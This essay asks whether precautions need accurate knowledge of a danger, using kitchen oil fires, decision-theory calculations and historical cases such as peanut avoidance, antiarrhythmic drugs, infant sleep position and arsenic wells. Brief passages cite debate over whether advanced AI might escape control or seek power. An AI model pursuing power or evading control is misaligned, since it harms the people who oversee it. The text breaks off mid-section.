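# Must a danger be known before precautions against it can work?

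## What does the claim say, and what does the oil fire show?

People who plan for risks often disagree about how much they need to know before they act. Some hold that a precaution works only if it fits the real danger, so anyone who misunderstands the danger has no effective precaution against it. This position comes up in medicine, public health, engineering and planning for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where specialists disagree about what the danger is and whether there is one. A pan of burning cooking oil is a simple example. Water, which puts out burning wood, can produce a fireball when poured on burning oil.

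### Why water makes an oil fire worse

Cooking oil is lighter than water, so a cup of water thrown into a pan of burning oil sinks instead of staying on top, where it might cool the flames. The oil is far above 100 °C, so the water boils almost at once. The steam takes up vastly more room than the water did, and as it bursts upward it carries burning oil with it. The oil breaks into droplets, which each meet fresh oxygen and all burn together. Nottinghamshire Fire and Rescue Service gives much the same account of chip pan fires.

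According to the St. Louis Department of Public Safety's *Refresher Course* (2012), instructors at a firefighting school used to show students the effect of water on an oil fire. An instructor in a fire suit would toss water onto a burning deep-fat fryer from an 8-ounce cup on the end of a ten-foot pole, and the fireball would rise thirty feet.

One cup can do that because water expands so much when it turns to steam. Firefighters quote a ratio of about 1,700 to 1, which a short calculation confirms. A gram of water takes up one millilitre and contains one eighteenth of a mole. A mole of gas at 100 °C and ordinary pressure fills about 30.6 litres, so the gram fills 30.6 ÷ 18, or 1.7 litres. If the whole cup boils, it makes roughly 400 litres of steam. In the University of Illinois Physics Van's *Water and Fires* (2020), a page of answers to questions from the public, a firefighter cites the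 1,700 figure and adds that he had understood the expansion to be exponentially higher in hotter fires. The physicists correct him. Steam at constant pressure expands only in proportion to its absolute temperature, so heating it from 100 °C to 300 °C takes the 1.7 litres to about 2.6.

A lid works because it keeps out the oxygen a fire needs. It also adds nothing that could boil in the oil. Science ABC's *Does Water Make A Grease Fire Worse?*, a popular explainer, recommends covering the pan, turning off the heat, and using an extinguisher made for cooking fats.

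People still put water on oil fires. *Firefighters warn people not to put water or a damp tea towel* (Essex County Fire and Rescue Service, 2024) reports that in August 2024 a homeowner in Laindon poured water on a burning frying pan and the flames expanded immediately. The Nottinghamshire crew went to a kitchen where the occupant had held the burning pan under the tap. The fire did not spread and the occupant was unhurt, which the service put down to luck. A measure *backfires* when it increases the harm people took it to reduce, or causes another harm as bad. Both people made the same mistake, but only one saw the flames grow, so the wrong measure does not always backfire. It still makes a bad outcome more likely, which is enough to rule it out when a lid is within reach.

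To match the measure to the fire, fire services use a standard system that sorts fires by what is burning. Science Times' *When Not To Use Water To Extinguish Fire?* (2024) lists Class A as solids such as wood, paper and cloth, Class B as flammable liquids, Class C as electrical fires, Class D as burning metal, and Class K as cooking oils and fats, which some lists put in Class B. Someone who can see what is burning and read the letter on the extinguisher can choose without knowing how the fire started, how big it is or how steam behaves.

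### The argument in steps

A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, such as hot oil, a germ, or a flaw in a system. *Risk* combines the chance that a hazard will cause harm with how bad the harm would be. A *precaution* is a measure people take before harm occurs, to prevent or reduce it. By this definition, putting a lid on a pan of burning oil still counts as a precaution, because the fire has not yet hurt the cook or spread to the kitchen.

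The argument from the oil fire then runs as follows.

1. Different hazards can look alike to the people who have to act.
2. A measure that reduces the harm from one hazard can increase the harm from another.
3. So people who do not know which hazard they face cannot tell whether a measure will help or hurt.
4. A precaution is effective only if the people who take it can tell that it will help.
5. Therefore no precaution is effective unless the people who take it know the hazard accurately.

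The oil fire is good evidence for premise 2 but poor evidence for premise 1. The homeowner in Laindon had been cooking with the pan when it caught fire, and presumably knew what was burning. The homeowner didn't know what water would do to burning oil.

Premise 3 is true of some measures and false of others. A cook who sees flames in a pan and cannot tell whether oil or a scrap of paper is burning does not know whether water is safe, but can be fairly confident that covering the pan with a lid is. To show that every measure is a gamble, the argument would need a further premise, that for each available measure there is some possible hazard on which it fails badly. That premise may hold in some situations, but the oil fire does not establish it in general, and the lid is a counterexample from the argument's own example.

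Premise 4 is false as it stands, because a cook who accidentally drops a lid on the pan still puts the fire out. Whether a measure works depends on the measure and the fire, and the cook's beliefs matter only because they affect which measure the cook picks. A defender of the argument can replace "effective" with "reliable", on the grounds that nobody can plan on being lucky. That repair seems fair, but the new premise requires only that people can tell the measure will help, and they can often tell that without an accurate account of the hazard.

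Three claims are easy to confuse. The first, the *strong claim*, is the conclusion above that no precaution works unless the people taking it know the hazard accurately. One working precaution against a hazard that nobody understood would refute it.

The narrower *conditional claim* is that accurate knowledge is necessary when the possible hazards call for different measures, the wrong measure does harm, and no affordable measure suits them all. The need for knowledge weakens if any of these conditions is missing. If water were useless on burning oil but harmless, a cook could try it and then try something else. If every pan came with a lid that could put out any fire, the cook would not need to identify the fuel.

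The *weak claim* is that better knowledge of a hazard makes precautions better on average. Hardly anybody would dispute this, and decision theorists can calculate what the extra knowledge is worth. But it is a mistake to defend the weak claim and then draw the strong claim's consequences from it. We would make nearly every decision better if we knew more, but that does not mean we should wait to decide, let alone that every choice made now is futile.

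### What there is to know about a hazard

"Accurately known" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person can have any of them without the others. A person can know that a danger exists, where it is, how it causes harm, how large the harm could be, and how a given measure would affect that harm.

Industrial robots show how engineers can guard against a danger when they know where it is but not what will cause it. According to a researcher writing in the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*, safety standards for factory robots grew from the idea that whoever can map the path of a robotic arm can bound its risk with a cage or a laser tripwire. To place the cage, engineers need to know how far the arm can reach. The cage then protects a worker who stays outside it, whether the arm swings because of a software bug, a worn joint or a careless operator. The researcher argues that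 this approach breaks down for robots that run on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, because such a robot invents its plan of action on the spot and nobody can map its path beforehand. Without that path, engineers don't know where the danger will be.

*Knowledge of the mechanism* is knowing how a hazard produces harm, step by step. In the oil fire, water sinks into oil hotter than 100 °C and turns to steam, which throws out droplets of oil. *Knowledge of what makes a difference* is knowing that changing one thing changes the harm, without knowing why. A student who has watched the fireball at the training school has this second kind of knowledge even if the instructor never mentions density. The firefighter who wrote to the Illinois physicists had part of the mechanism wrong, but his error gave him no reason to use water on oil or to withhold it from wood.

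The size of the fire has little effect on whether a lid is better than water, but it matters a great deal to whether the cook should be near the fire at all. Nottinghamshire Fire and Rescue Service asks people never to tackle a fire themselves, especially a pan fire. On that advice, people should leave a burning pan to the fire service, and the caller need not know what class of fire it is. Someone still has to know, but it doesn't have to be the person who takes the first step.

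The oil fire shows that one of the five is essential, namely how the harm responds to the measure. A cook who knows that a lid stops the fire and water spreads it can act well while knowing almost nothing else about it. Without that knowledge, even a cook who understands the chemistry of fats in detail might throw water on the fire.

A defender of the strong claim, or of something near it, can reasonably ask how anyone knows what a measure will do. For kitchen fires, people know from experience, including easily repeated tests with a ten-foot pole on an open field. A hazard that has never done any harm may have no such record, so the prediction has to come from another source, most obviously an understanding of the mechanism. Knowledge of the mechanism therefore matters more when experience is thin and safe trials are impossible. It isn't always required, though, because some measures, like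 the cage, depend on very little of the mechanism.

### Where the kitchen is an easy case

Planners would call the lid a *robust precaution* because it does acceptably well whichever of the possible hazards is the real one. It smothers a small oil fire and many other kinds of small fire that fit under it. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length plan for building benevolent AI, Yudkowsky (2001) notes that a minivan can cross a bridge designed for tanks, but a tank may not be able to cross one designed for minivans. Engineers who do not know which vehicles will come can therefore design for the tank.

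This works because vehicles differ in weight, and preparing for the heaviest also covers the lighter ones. Water, however, helps put out burning wood but makes an oil fire worse, so no amount is the cautious choice for both. Overbuilding can therefore substitute for knowledge when hazards differ in degree, but when they differ in kind, planners need a precaution that works against all of them, as a lid does against both fires, and there may not be one. The conditional claim includes the word "affordable" because even overbuilding has a limit. As Yudkowsky concedes, engineers can always make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible to solve.

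The oil fire example also starts rather late, leaving out the stage at which ignorance is least harmful. Once the pan is alight, the choice of measure depends heavily on the fuel, but half an hour earlier it hardly did. Essex County Fire and Rescue Service advises staying with the cooking, and a cook who stays by the hob has a better chance of catching trouble early, with oil or with anything else.

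The cook can see the fire, but people still argue about whether advanced AI is dangerous and in what way. In 2001, Yudkowsky thought there was a danger but complained that films had trained the public "to worry about exactly the wrong things", chiefly resentful machines that rebel as a mistreated human might. He also warned that people who feel threatened want to do something, even if it makes matters worse. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, is the raw power it would confer, whether or not a system escapes control. He thinks that much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue, speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, some work meant as a precaution is adding to the danger, as water does when thrown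 on burning oil.

Others doubt that AI poses the danger that the burning pan stands for. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* describes the views of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, under the name of the Princeton School. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical that future AI systems will be able to take power in the physical world, or will have a motive to try, and they want policymakers to concentrate on specific threats such as cyberattacks and synthetic viruses. Measures that fit this view include regulating the laboratories that synthesise viruses and keeping power plants off the internet. Both would help somewhat whether the attacker is a person, a person with an AI system, or an AI system alone, so people could agree on them while disagreeing about whether AI will try to take power. But these measures cover only some of the dangers,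 and someone who fears a superintelligent system would not accept them as sufficient.

A cook who covers a pan that turns out not to be burning loses only a few seconds. Most precautions outside the kitchen have greater drawbacks, and planners have to take these into account when the danger may not exist.

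## When does choosing a precaution require knowing the danger?

Decision theorists weigh the drawbacks of a precaution against its benefits by listing *states*, the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control, and *actions*, the things the chooser might do. They give each pairing a *loss*, a number for how badly that action turns out in that state. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes the standard version, which L. J. Savage published in 1954. Savage scored outcomes by how good they are, and a loss is the same score with its sign reversed. He proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few coherence conditions chooses as if they had given each state a probability and picked the action with the lowest *expected loss*, the average of an action's losses weighted by the probabilities of the states.

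### A pan that may or may not hold oil

Suppose a cook finds a pan in flames and can't see what is burning. The cook puts the chance that it is oil at 0.2 and the chance that it is something ordinary, such as paper or a wooden spoon, at 0.8. The losses in this example are made up, and their unit is arbitrary.

| Measure | Loss if ordinary | Loss if oil | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 1 | 100 | 20.8 |
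| Smother | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Leave it | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The expected loss for water is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100, and the others are calculated the same way. Smothering is a little awkward on an ordinary fire, but it has by far the lowest expected loss.

It also beats leaving the fire alone in both columns. One action *dominates* another when it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one, and the cook can rule out a dominated action without estimating any probabilities. Neither water nor smothering dominates the other, so the choice between them depends on how likely oil is. If the chance of oil is p, the expected loss is 1 + 99p for water and 10 − 5p for smothering, so water is better only when p is below about 8.7%. The cook doesn't need to know p exactly, since smothering is the better choice for any estimate above 9%.

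If the cook could find out for certain which kind of fire it was before acting, the cook would pour water on an ordinary fire, for a loss of 1, and smother an oil fire, for a loss of 5. The expected loss, calculated before the cook looks, is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The *value of information* is the reduction in expected loss from learning something before choosing, which here is 9 − 1.8 = 7.2. Looking first is worthwhile only if the delay adds less than 7.2 to the expected loss.

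The 7.2-point gain comes entirely from ordinary fires, which make up eight in ten cases. Knowing that a fire is ordinary lets the cook switch from smothering it to using water, which saves 9 points. Finding out that a fire is oil changes nothing, because a cook who couldn't identify it would have smothered it anyway and avoided the fireball.

Knowing whether the fire is an oil fire is worth most, about 8.2, when the chance of oil is 8.7% and the cook has no reason to prefer water or the lid. At even odds, when the cook is most unsure about the oil, it is worth only 4.5, because smothering is then clearly the right choice.

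### Why free knowledge helps on average

Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the cook has a test that is right 90% of the time for either kind of fire. The next table splits each measure's expected loss into the part from "ordinary" results and the part from "oil" results.

| Measure | Result "ordinary" | Result "oil" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour water | 2.72 | 18.08 | 20.8 |
| Smother | 7.30 | 1.70 | 9 |
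| Leave it | 29.60 | 10.40 | 40 |

Out of a hundred fires, for example, 72 are ordinary fires that the test identifies correctly and 2 are oil fires that it misses. Using water on all of those gives 0.72 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.72. Without the test, the cook has to choose the same row for both columns, and the lowest total is 9. With it, the cook can choose the smallest entry in each column, 2.72 and 1.70, for a total of 4.42. The test is worth the difference, about 4.6.

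Taking the best entry in each column can never come out worse than taking the best row, whatever the numbers. The statistician I. J. Good built a theorem on this in a three-page note of 1967. If g(a, k) is the part of action a's expected loss that arises when the test gives result k, then

Σₖ minₐ g(a, k) ≤ minₐ Σₖ g(a, k)

The left side is the expected loss of someone who looks first, and the right side is the expected loss of someone who doesn't. As Torsell explains, looking is strictly better unless the result would make no difference to the choice. A test that is right only 70% of the time would not change this cook's choice. After a result of "ordinary", the chance of oil is still 9.7%, so the cook smothers the fire either way. The test would have to be right about 73% of the time to be useful.

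Philosophers had asked for decades why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide, and Good was answering that question. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson illustrated it in a 1931 paper with a playing card lying face down. The chance that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3 in 13. Someone who notices a mark on its back, and knows that a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, would put the chance at 1 in 5. Both figures are correct for the evidence behind them, yet anyone would rather use the second when betting. Torsell shows that Hosiasson had an argument close to Good's, and that Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

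The theorem covers only free knowledge. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow point out that "free" means without loss of any kind, including time and missed opportunities. A planner who cites Good as a reason to wait for more research therefore has to subtract whatever would be lost by waiting from the value of that research.

Checking what the danger is must also leave it unchanged. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. When it is needed, Costello says he is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago. Skyrms adds that the proof assumes people are certain they will interpret the result correctly and act on it. A cook who expects to panic on hearing "oil" and run the tap doesn't meet that assumption.

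Knowing the danger helps only on average, even when finding out takes no time or effort. In two fires out of a hundred, the 90% test leads the cook to pour water on oil, which a cook who smothers everything never does. The test still comes out ahead in the calculation, which includes those two fireballs, but the cooks who get them would have been better off smothering the fire.

Philosophers have looked for exceptions to the theorem. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and would rather not learn first who the villain is. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, hold that such knowledge isn't free, because it changes what the outcomes are worth. In a stranger case from Ahmed and Salow, someone glances at a clock with sixty unmarked positions and can place the hand only to within one position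 on either side. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities, two of which are even. An odd position therefore always makes "even" look likelier, and an even position makes "odd" look likelier, so someone who bets on odd or even after looking will reliably bet wrong. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that the example relies on disputed views about what someone learns from a glance. For most hazards, the harm from delay is a much bigger problem than either puzzle.

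### Deriving the conditional claim

The conditional claim requires that the hazards call for different measures, that the wrong measure does harm, and that no affordable measure suits all the hazards. Changing the fire example a little at a time shows how much each condition matters.

With a better lid, smothering would lose 1 on an ordinary fire and 5 on oil, and no other option would do better in either state. Its expected loss would be 1.8, the same as with perfect knowledge, so knowing what is burning would not reduce the loss. The cook would have an excellent precaution without that knowledge, which refutes the strong claim. The original numbers were already evidence against that claim. Smothering an unidentified fire cut the expected loss from 40 to 9, and perfect knowledge would only have cut it further to 1.8.

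The cook relies on the numbers in the table, but they describe how fires in general respond to each measure. A cook can know all of them without knowing which fire is in the pan.

Without the lid, pouring water has an expected loss of 20.8 and leaving the fire alone has an expected loss of 40. A cook who knew the fuel would use water on ordinary fires and leave oil fires alone, for an expected loss of 8.8, so knowing the fuel is now worth 12. All three conditions of the conditional claim hold. Yet pouring water without knowing the fuel roughly halves the expected loss compared with doing nothing, even though it backfires one time in five.

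The cook needs to know the fuel only when the chance of oil is above about 39%. Above that level, no precaution chosen without knowing the fuel is better than doing nothing. At even odds, using water has an expected loss of 50.5, so the cook should leave the fire alone, and knowing the fuel would reduce the expected loss by 19.5. The conditional claim therefore needs a fourth condition, that the hazards that make a measure backfire are likely enough, or the backfire bad enough, to outweigh the good the measure does against other hazards.

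The condition about harm matters mainly when a harmless mistake allows a second try. Suppose the cook has the original lid but only one try, and water on oil is useless but harmless, with a loss of 40. Water's expected loss is then 8.8, just below smothering's 9, and knowing the fuel in advance is worth 7.0, hardly less than before. If the cook can instead pour water, see it fail, and then smother the oil for a total loss of 10, the expected loss falls to 2.8 and knowing the fuel is worth only 1. Planners who rely on trial and error therefore need mistakes that are harmless and quickly noticed.

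Cost also matters, because a measure that suits every hazard doesn't help people who can't afford it. If providing the original lid added 12 to the loss every time, smothering's expected loss would be 21, and the cook would do slightly better using water, with its losses unchanged.

One formula covers the value of perfect knowledge in all the cases where the cook gets a single try. For each state, take the amount by which a measure's loss exceeds the lowest loss available in that state, which decision theorists call its *regret*. Then

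value of perfect knowledge = minₐ Σₛ p(s) × regret(a, s)

where p(s) is the probability of state s. In other words, it is the smallest expected regret of any measure. In the original example, smothering has a regret of 9 on ordinary fires and 0 on oil, which gives 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Planners can put up with a good deal of ignorance if they have one measure whose regret is small in every state that is at all likely.

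### When nobody can tell whether a measure helps or harms

So far the cook has had a probability for oil, but planners often have only conflicting arguments. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes two situations in which people can feel they have no idea what their actions will do.

Helping an old lady across the road might, through an absurdly long chain of events, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might do the same in just as many ways and just as plausibly. These possibilities cancel out in the expected value, so Greaves thinks people can ignore them. The choice is harder when there are specific reasons to think one action has better unforeseen consequences, specific reasons to think the other does, and no clear way to weigh them.

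Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The effect may be larger than the benefit to the children. These arguments may not balance, so the evaluators can't assume they cancel out.

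Greaves considers whether people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of one. Suppose the cook can say only that the chance of oil is between 10% and 60%, and there is no lid. Water's expected loss then ranges from 10.9 to 60.4, on either side of the 40 for leaving the fire. Greaves discusses three rules for such cases, none of which tells the cook which action to choose. A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the cook may do either. A restrictive rule forbids an action if some alternative is better on any of them, so the cook may do neither. On the rule she finds most promising, it is indeterminate whether either action is permissible.

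With the original lid back in the kitchen, the cook still can't tell whether water would help or harm, but no longer needs to know. Smothering's expected loss falls from 9.5 to 7 across the range of probabilities, and at every point it is lower than that of using water or leaving the fire alone.

Without such a measure, even Good's theorem can fail. Bradley and Steele imagine ten black and ten white marbles divided between two urns, ten to each, in unknown proportions. A coin toss picks an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and a bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the bettor learns which urn was picked, the chance of black is one half and the bet's expected value is 1. Afterwards, because nobody knows how the marbles were divided, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1 and the expected value anything from −1 to 3. People who always choose the option with the best worst case would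 take the bet before learning which urn it is and refuse it afterwards, so they would pay to avoid finding out. Bradley and Steele regard this as irrational and defend a more permissive rule, which allows people to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires them to.

Some decision theorists would say the cook should just settle on a probability. Greaves concedes that they may be right, and notes that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children often has the same structure but doesn't paralyse people. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that her distinction between the two situations fails and that the problem is worse than she allows. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, also thinks the problem is real, but sketches a formal treatment that doesn't use sets of probabilities.

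Settling on a number makes the calculation possible again. A cook without a lid should pour water if she settles on 30%, and leave the fire alone if she settles on 45%. But if she has no grounds for preferring one figure to the other, her choice of what to do is arbitrary too.

### When the list of hazards is incomplete

Every calculation above also assumes that the fire is either ordinary or oil. Suppose that one burning pan in ten is a live electric fryer, a possibility the cook hasn't considered. The other nine are ordinary or oil in the old ratio of four to one, so the cook has the right odds between those two. Suppose also that using water on the fryer causes a loss of 100 and smothering it causes a loss of 10. With the original losses for the other fires, a cook who smothers everything has a true expected loss of 9.1.

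Suppose the cook now has a free test that detects oil without error. When the result is negative, the cook concludes that the fire is ordinary and pours water, sometimes onto the fryer. The true expected loss rises to 11.6, so the cook would have been better off without the test.

Galanis (2015), in *The value of information under unawareness*, reaches the same conclusion with a formal model. People can assign correct probabilities to every event they are aware of, and understand their options and payoffs, yet still do worse with more information because their unawareness leads them to misread it.

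Dominance also depends on which states are on the list. Smothering the fire beat leaving it alone in both states the cook considered. But if the flame comes from leaking gas, putting it out may let the gas collect and explode, at a loss of, say, 500, against 40 for leaving it alone. With the odds of ordinary and oil fires still at four to one, leaving the fire would be the better choice if the chance of gas were above about 6%. The cook could add "something else" to the list, but would then need to know how each measure performs against it, which depends on what it is.

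Quiggin (2016), in *The value of information and the value of awareness*, tries to put a value on becoming aware of a possibility one hadn't considered. In his model the value of awareness and the value of information add up to a constant, so the more valuable it is to discover that a possibility exists, the less valuable it is to learn which of the possibilities is true. An observer who knows about the fryer can work out what awareness of it would be worth to the cook, but the cook can't do this without first thinking of the fryer.

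## Which precautions did harm because the danger was misjudged?

People have made the cook's mistakes on a huge scale in medicine and public health, and researchers have later measured the results. Parents kept peanuts from babies and put babies to sleep face down. Doctors gave heart patients drugs to steady the heartbeat, and villagers in Bangladesh drank from wells to avoid germs. All had sensible reasons, but their precautions went wrong in different ways. A precaution can worsen the hazard it is meant to prevent, as water worsens an oil fire. It can treat a warning sign without treating the cause, or remove one danger and introduce another.

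### Keeping peanuts from babies

Peanut makes an allergic child ill, so keeping it away from babies seemed the obvious way to prevent the allergy. In 1998 the UK Department of Health, worried by a rise in peanut allergy, advised that babies from allergy-prone families should avoid peanuts until the age of three, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*. American paediatricians issued similar guidance in 2000. Both extended the advice to mothers during pregnancy and breastfeeding.

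Health authorities withdrew the advice in 2008 and 2009 because studies kept failing to show that avoiding peanuts helped. It was still unclear whether avoidance did harm. A comparison of children in Britain and Israel suggested that it might, and Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues (2015) describe this comparison as the origin of their study, *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy*. Jewish children in Britain were ten times as likely to develop peanut allergy as Israeli children of similar ancestry. British babies typically ate no peanut in their first year, while Israeli babies usually started at about seven months.

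For the trial, called LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), the researchers recruited 640 babies aged four to eleven months with severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. They left out 76 others whose skin tests suggested they were probably already allergic. They randomly assigned the babies either to avoid peanut until age five or to eat at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, mostly in a puffed snack called Bamba. At five, nearly all the children ate a measured dose of peanut under supervision.

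Among the 530 children whose first skin test was negative, 13.7% of those who avoided peanut were allergic, compared with 1.9% of those who ate it. Among the 98 who reacted slightly to the first test, the rates were 35.3% and 10.6%. The *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* combines the two groups, which gives rates of 17.2% and 3.2%, or one case prevented for every seven babies who ate peanut. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* describes a follow-up which found that the protection lasted through a year without peanut.

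The families knew which group they were in because the researchers had no placebo for Bamba, but the researchers tested for allergy with a supervised dose of peanut, which left little room for wishful reporting. A more serious limit is that LEAP had no third group of families who received no instructions. The harm done by the official advice depends on how many parents would have given their babies peanut early without it, and the trial couldn't measure that. Du Toit and colleagues conclude only that the result "raises questions about the usefulness of deliberate avoidance".

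Some babies in the trial already showed signs of sensitivity to peanut although they had never eaten it. The researchers suggest that traces in the home reach a baby through the skin and prime the allergy, while eating peanut leads the body to tolerate it. Even in families who avoided peanut, dust from the child's bed contained some when the child was five. If they are right, avoidance made allergy more likely because it removed the protective exposure and left the harmful one.

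The people who wrote the 1998 advice didn't know any of this, and Du Toit and colleagues still call oral tolerance "incompletely understood". But finding the mistake didn't require understanding oral tolerance. A comparison of two countries suggested the advice was wrong, and a trial that could have started in 1998 confirmed that eating peanut was better than avoiding it.

### Treating the warning sign

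People who have survived a heart attack often have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a risk factor for death, and doctors often treated them with drugs that suppress them (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991, *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*). According to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, doctors prescribed the drugs without verified evidence that they reduced sudden death.

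*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide, one of the drugs, to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives. Its doctors first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. So by the standard doctors had been using, the treatment was working in every patient who entered the comparison.

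The investigators stopped the flecainide and encainide arms early. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count after an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbances of heart rhythm, the kind of death the drugs were supposed to prevent. Investigators also stopped a second trial, of a third drug, moricizine, early because more of the patients on it died, even though it suppressed the extra beats.

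If the extra beats are a symptom of damaged heart muscle, suppressing them leaves the damage as it was. That would explain why the drugs did no good, but not why patients died. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that doctors attribute the deaths to the drugs' effect in hearts with scars and a poor blood supply. Focusing on the extra beats also hid the harm, because a doctor who saw fewer of them on a patient's heart trace had good reason to continue the treatment.

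Cardiologists knew a good deal about the mechanism, including how the drugs act on the channels that carry sodium into heart cells. But they had lacked a test that measured the drugs' effect on deaths rather than on heartbeats. The trial's result led them to work out in more detail what each drug does.

Guidelines may also have overcorrected. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* argues that they ruled out the whole class of drugs for nearly every kind of structural heart disease, although the trial had studied only people with a previous heart attack, few of whom had received modern treatment to restore the blood supply. If so, the restriction, which was meant to prevent the harm done by an earlier precaution, also went beyond the evidence.

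### Laying babies on their fronts

Advice about how babies should sleep got worse between the 1940s and the 1960s. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues, 2005) traced this advice through 83 books and pamphlets and compared it with the research available at the time. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) is a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after an autopsy, a study of the scene and a review of the medical history.

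In 1944 Abramson, a pathologist in New York State, noticed that two-thirds of the babies whose deaths he put down to suffocation had been lying face down, though most babies at the time slept in other positions. A campaign against front sleeping followed, but it didn't last. In 1945 Woolley, a paediatrician, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets and with a rubber sheet. He found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet, and that babies moved when something obstructed their breathing. He also objected that the suffocation theory made parents feel guilty.

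Woolley's experiment gave a reason to doubt that babies were suffocating, but it didn't address Abramson's observation that the babies who died were unusually often face down. Abramson had some evidence that position mattered, though suffocation may have been the wrong explanation. When other doctors gave up that explanation, they also dropped the warning.

Dr Benjamin Spock recommended that babies sleep on their backs in the 1955 edition of *Baby and Child Care*, and on their fronts in the 1956 edition. By 1958 he was arguing that a baby on its back is more likely to choke on vomit and may flatten one side of its head. Other writers repeated this, or added that sleeping on the front relieved wind or made breathing easier. A substantial share of the childcare guides recommended front sleeping until 1988, based on what Gilbert and colleagues call untested theory.

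Evidence against putting babies to sleep on their fronts accumulated slowly. Gilbert and colleagues found 40 studies that compared the sleeping positions of babies who died with those of healthy babies, and combined their results in order of publication. By 1970, after the first two studies, the odds of death were 2.93 times as high for babies on their fronts as for babies on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). They estimate that reviewing the evidence systematically from 1970 onwards might have prevented over 10,000 deaths in the UK, and at least 50,000 in Europe, the USA and Australasia.

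That estimate assumes that someone would have acted on two studies with a very wide margin of error, and that parents would have listened. When Gilbert and colleagues compared front sleeping with all other positions combined, the difference didn't reach statistical significance until 1986. Even counting from 1986, the warning was available several years before most parents heard it.

The advice also made its own harm harder to see. In studies from before the advice changed, front sleeping roughly tripled the odds of death (an odds ratio of 2.95). In later studies the odds ratio was 6.91. Gilbert and colleagues suspect that careful families, whose babies were at low risk for other reasons, were the most likely to follow the current advice. While experts recommended front sleeping, these families would have made it look safer than it was. After the advice changed, they would have switched,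 leaving higher-risk babies sleeping on their fronts and making the later figure too high. The same problem can arise whenever planners judge a precaution by what happens to the people who chose to take it.

Campaigns against front sleeping began in earnest around 1990. In studies summarised in Skyscape's *Advice to Avoid Prone Sleeping in the Prevention of Sudden Infant Death*, the rate of SIDS roughly halved afterwards, although in some countries it had started to fall before the campaign, according to AAFP's *Clinical Evidence Handbook*. For the United States, *Nonsupine Sleep Position Among US Infants* (Ding, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharp decline in the late 1990s, but still about 3,500 sleep-related infant deaths a year.

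Spock's fear that babies would choke on their backs turned out to be unfounded. *Maternal knowledge and practice of safe infant sleep position in South Ethiopia* gives the current medical view that lying on the back on a flat surface doesn't raise the risk, even for babies with reflux. He was partly right about flat heads. *Prevalence and Temporal Trends of Deformational Plagiocephaly and Brachycephaly in Finland* reports that they became more common there as back sleeping spread. Front sleeping protected babies from misshapen heads but exposed them to a much greater danger that few of the guides took seriously.

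Doctors didn't know the mechanism of SIDS in 1956 and still don't, since a death with a known cause no longer counts as SIDS. But they reversed the advice after comparing where babies slept. This is a problem for the strong claim because people corrected a deadly mistake, and replaced it with a precaution that seems to work, without an accurate account of the hazard.

### Wells that drew up arsenic

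Ponds and rivers in Bangladesh carried the germs that cause diarrhoea, which killed many infants and children. From the 1970s the United Nations Children's Fund (UNICEF) and the government installed tube wells, which are narrow pipes, usually less than 200 metres deep, with a hand pump on top. Private suppliers later added millions more. The wells achieved their purpose, as their water was nearly free of germs. *Contamination of drinking-water by arsenic in Bangladesh* (Smith, Lingas and Rahman, 2000) explains that nobody tested the water for arsenic, because experts didn't think of arsenic as a problem in water supplies and the standard tests left it out.

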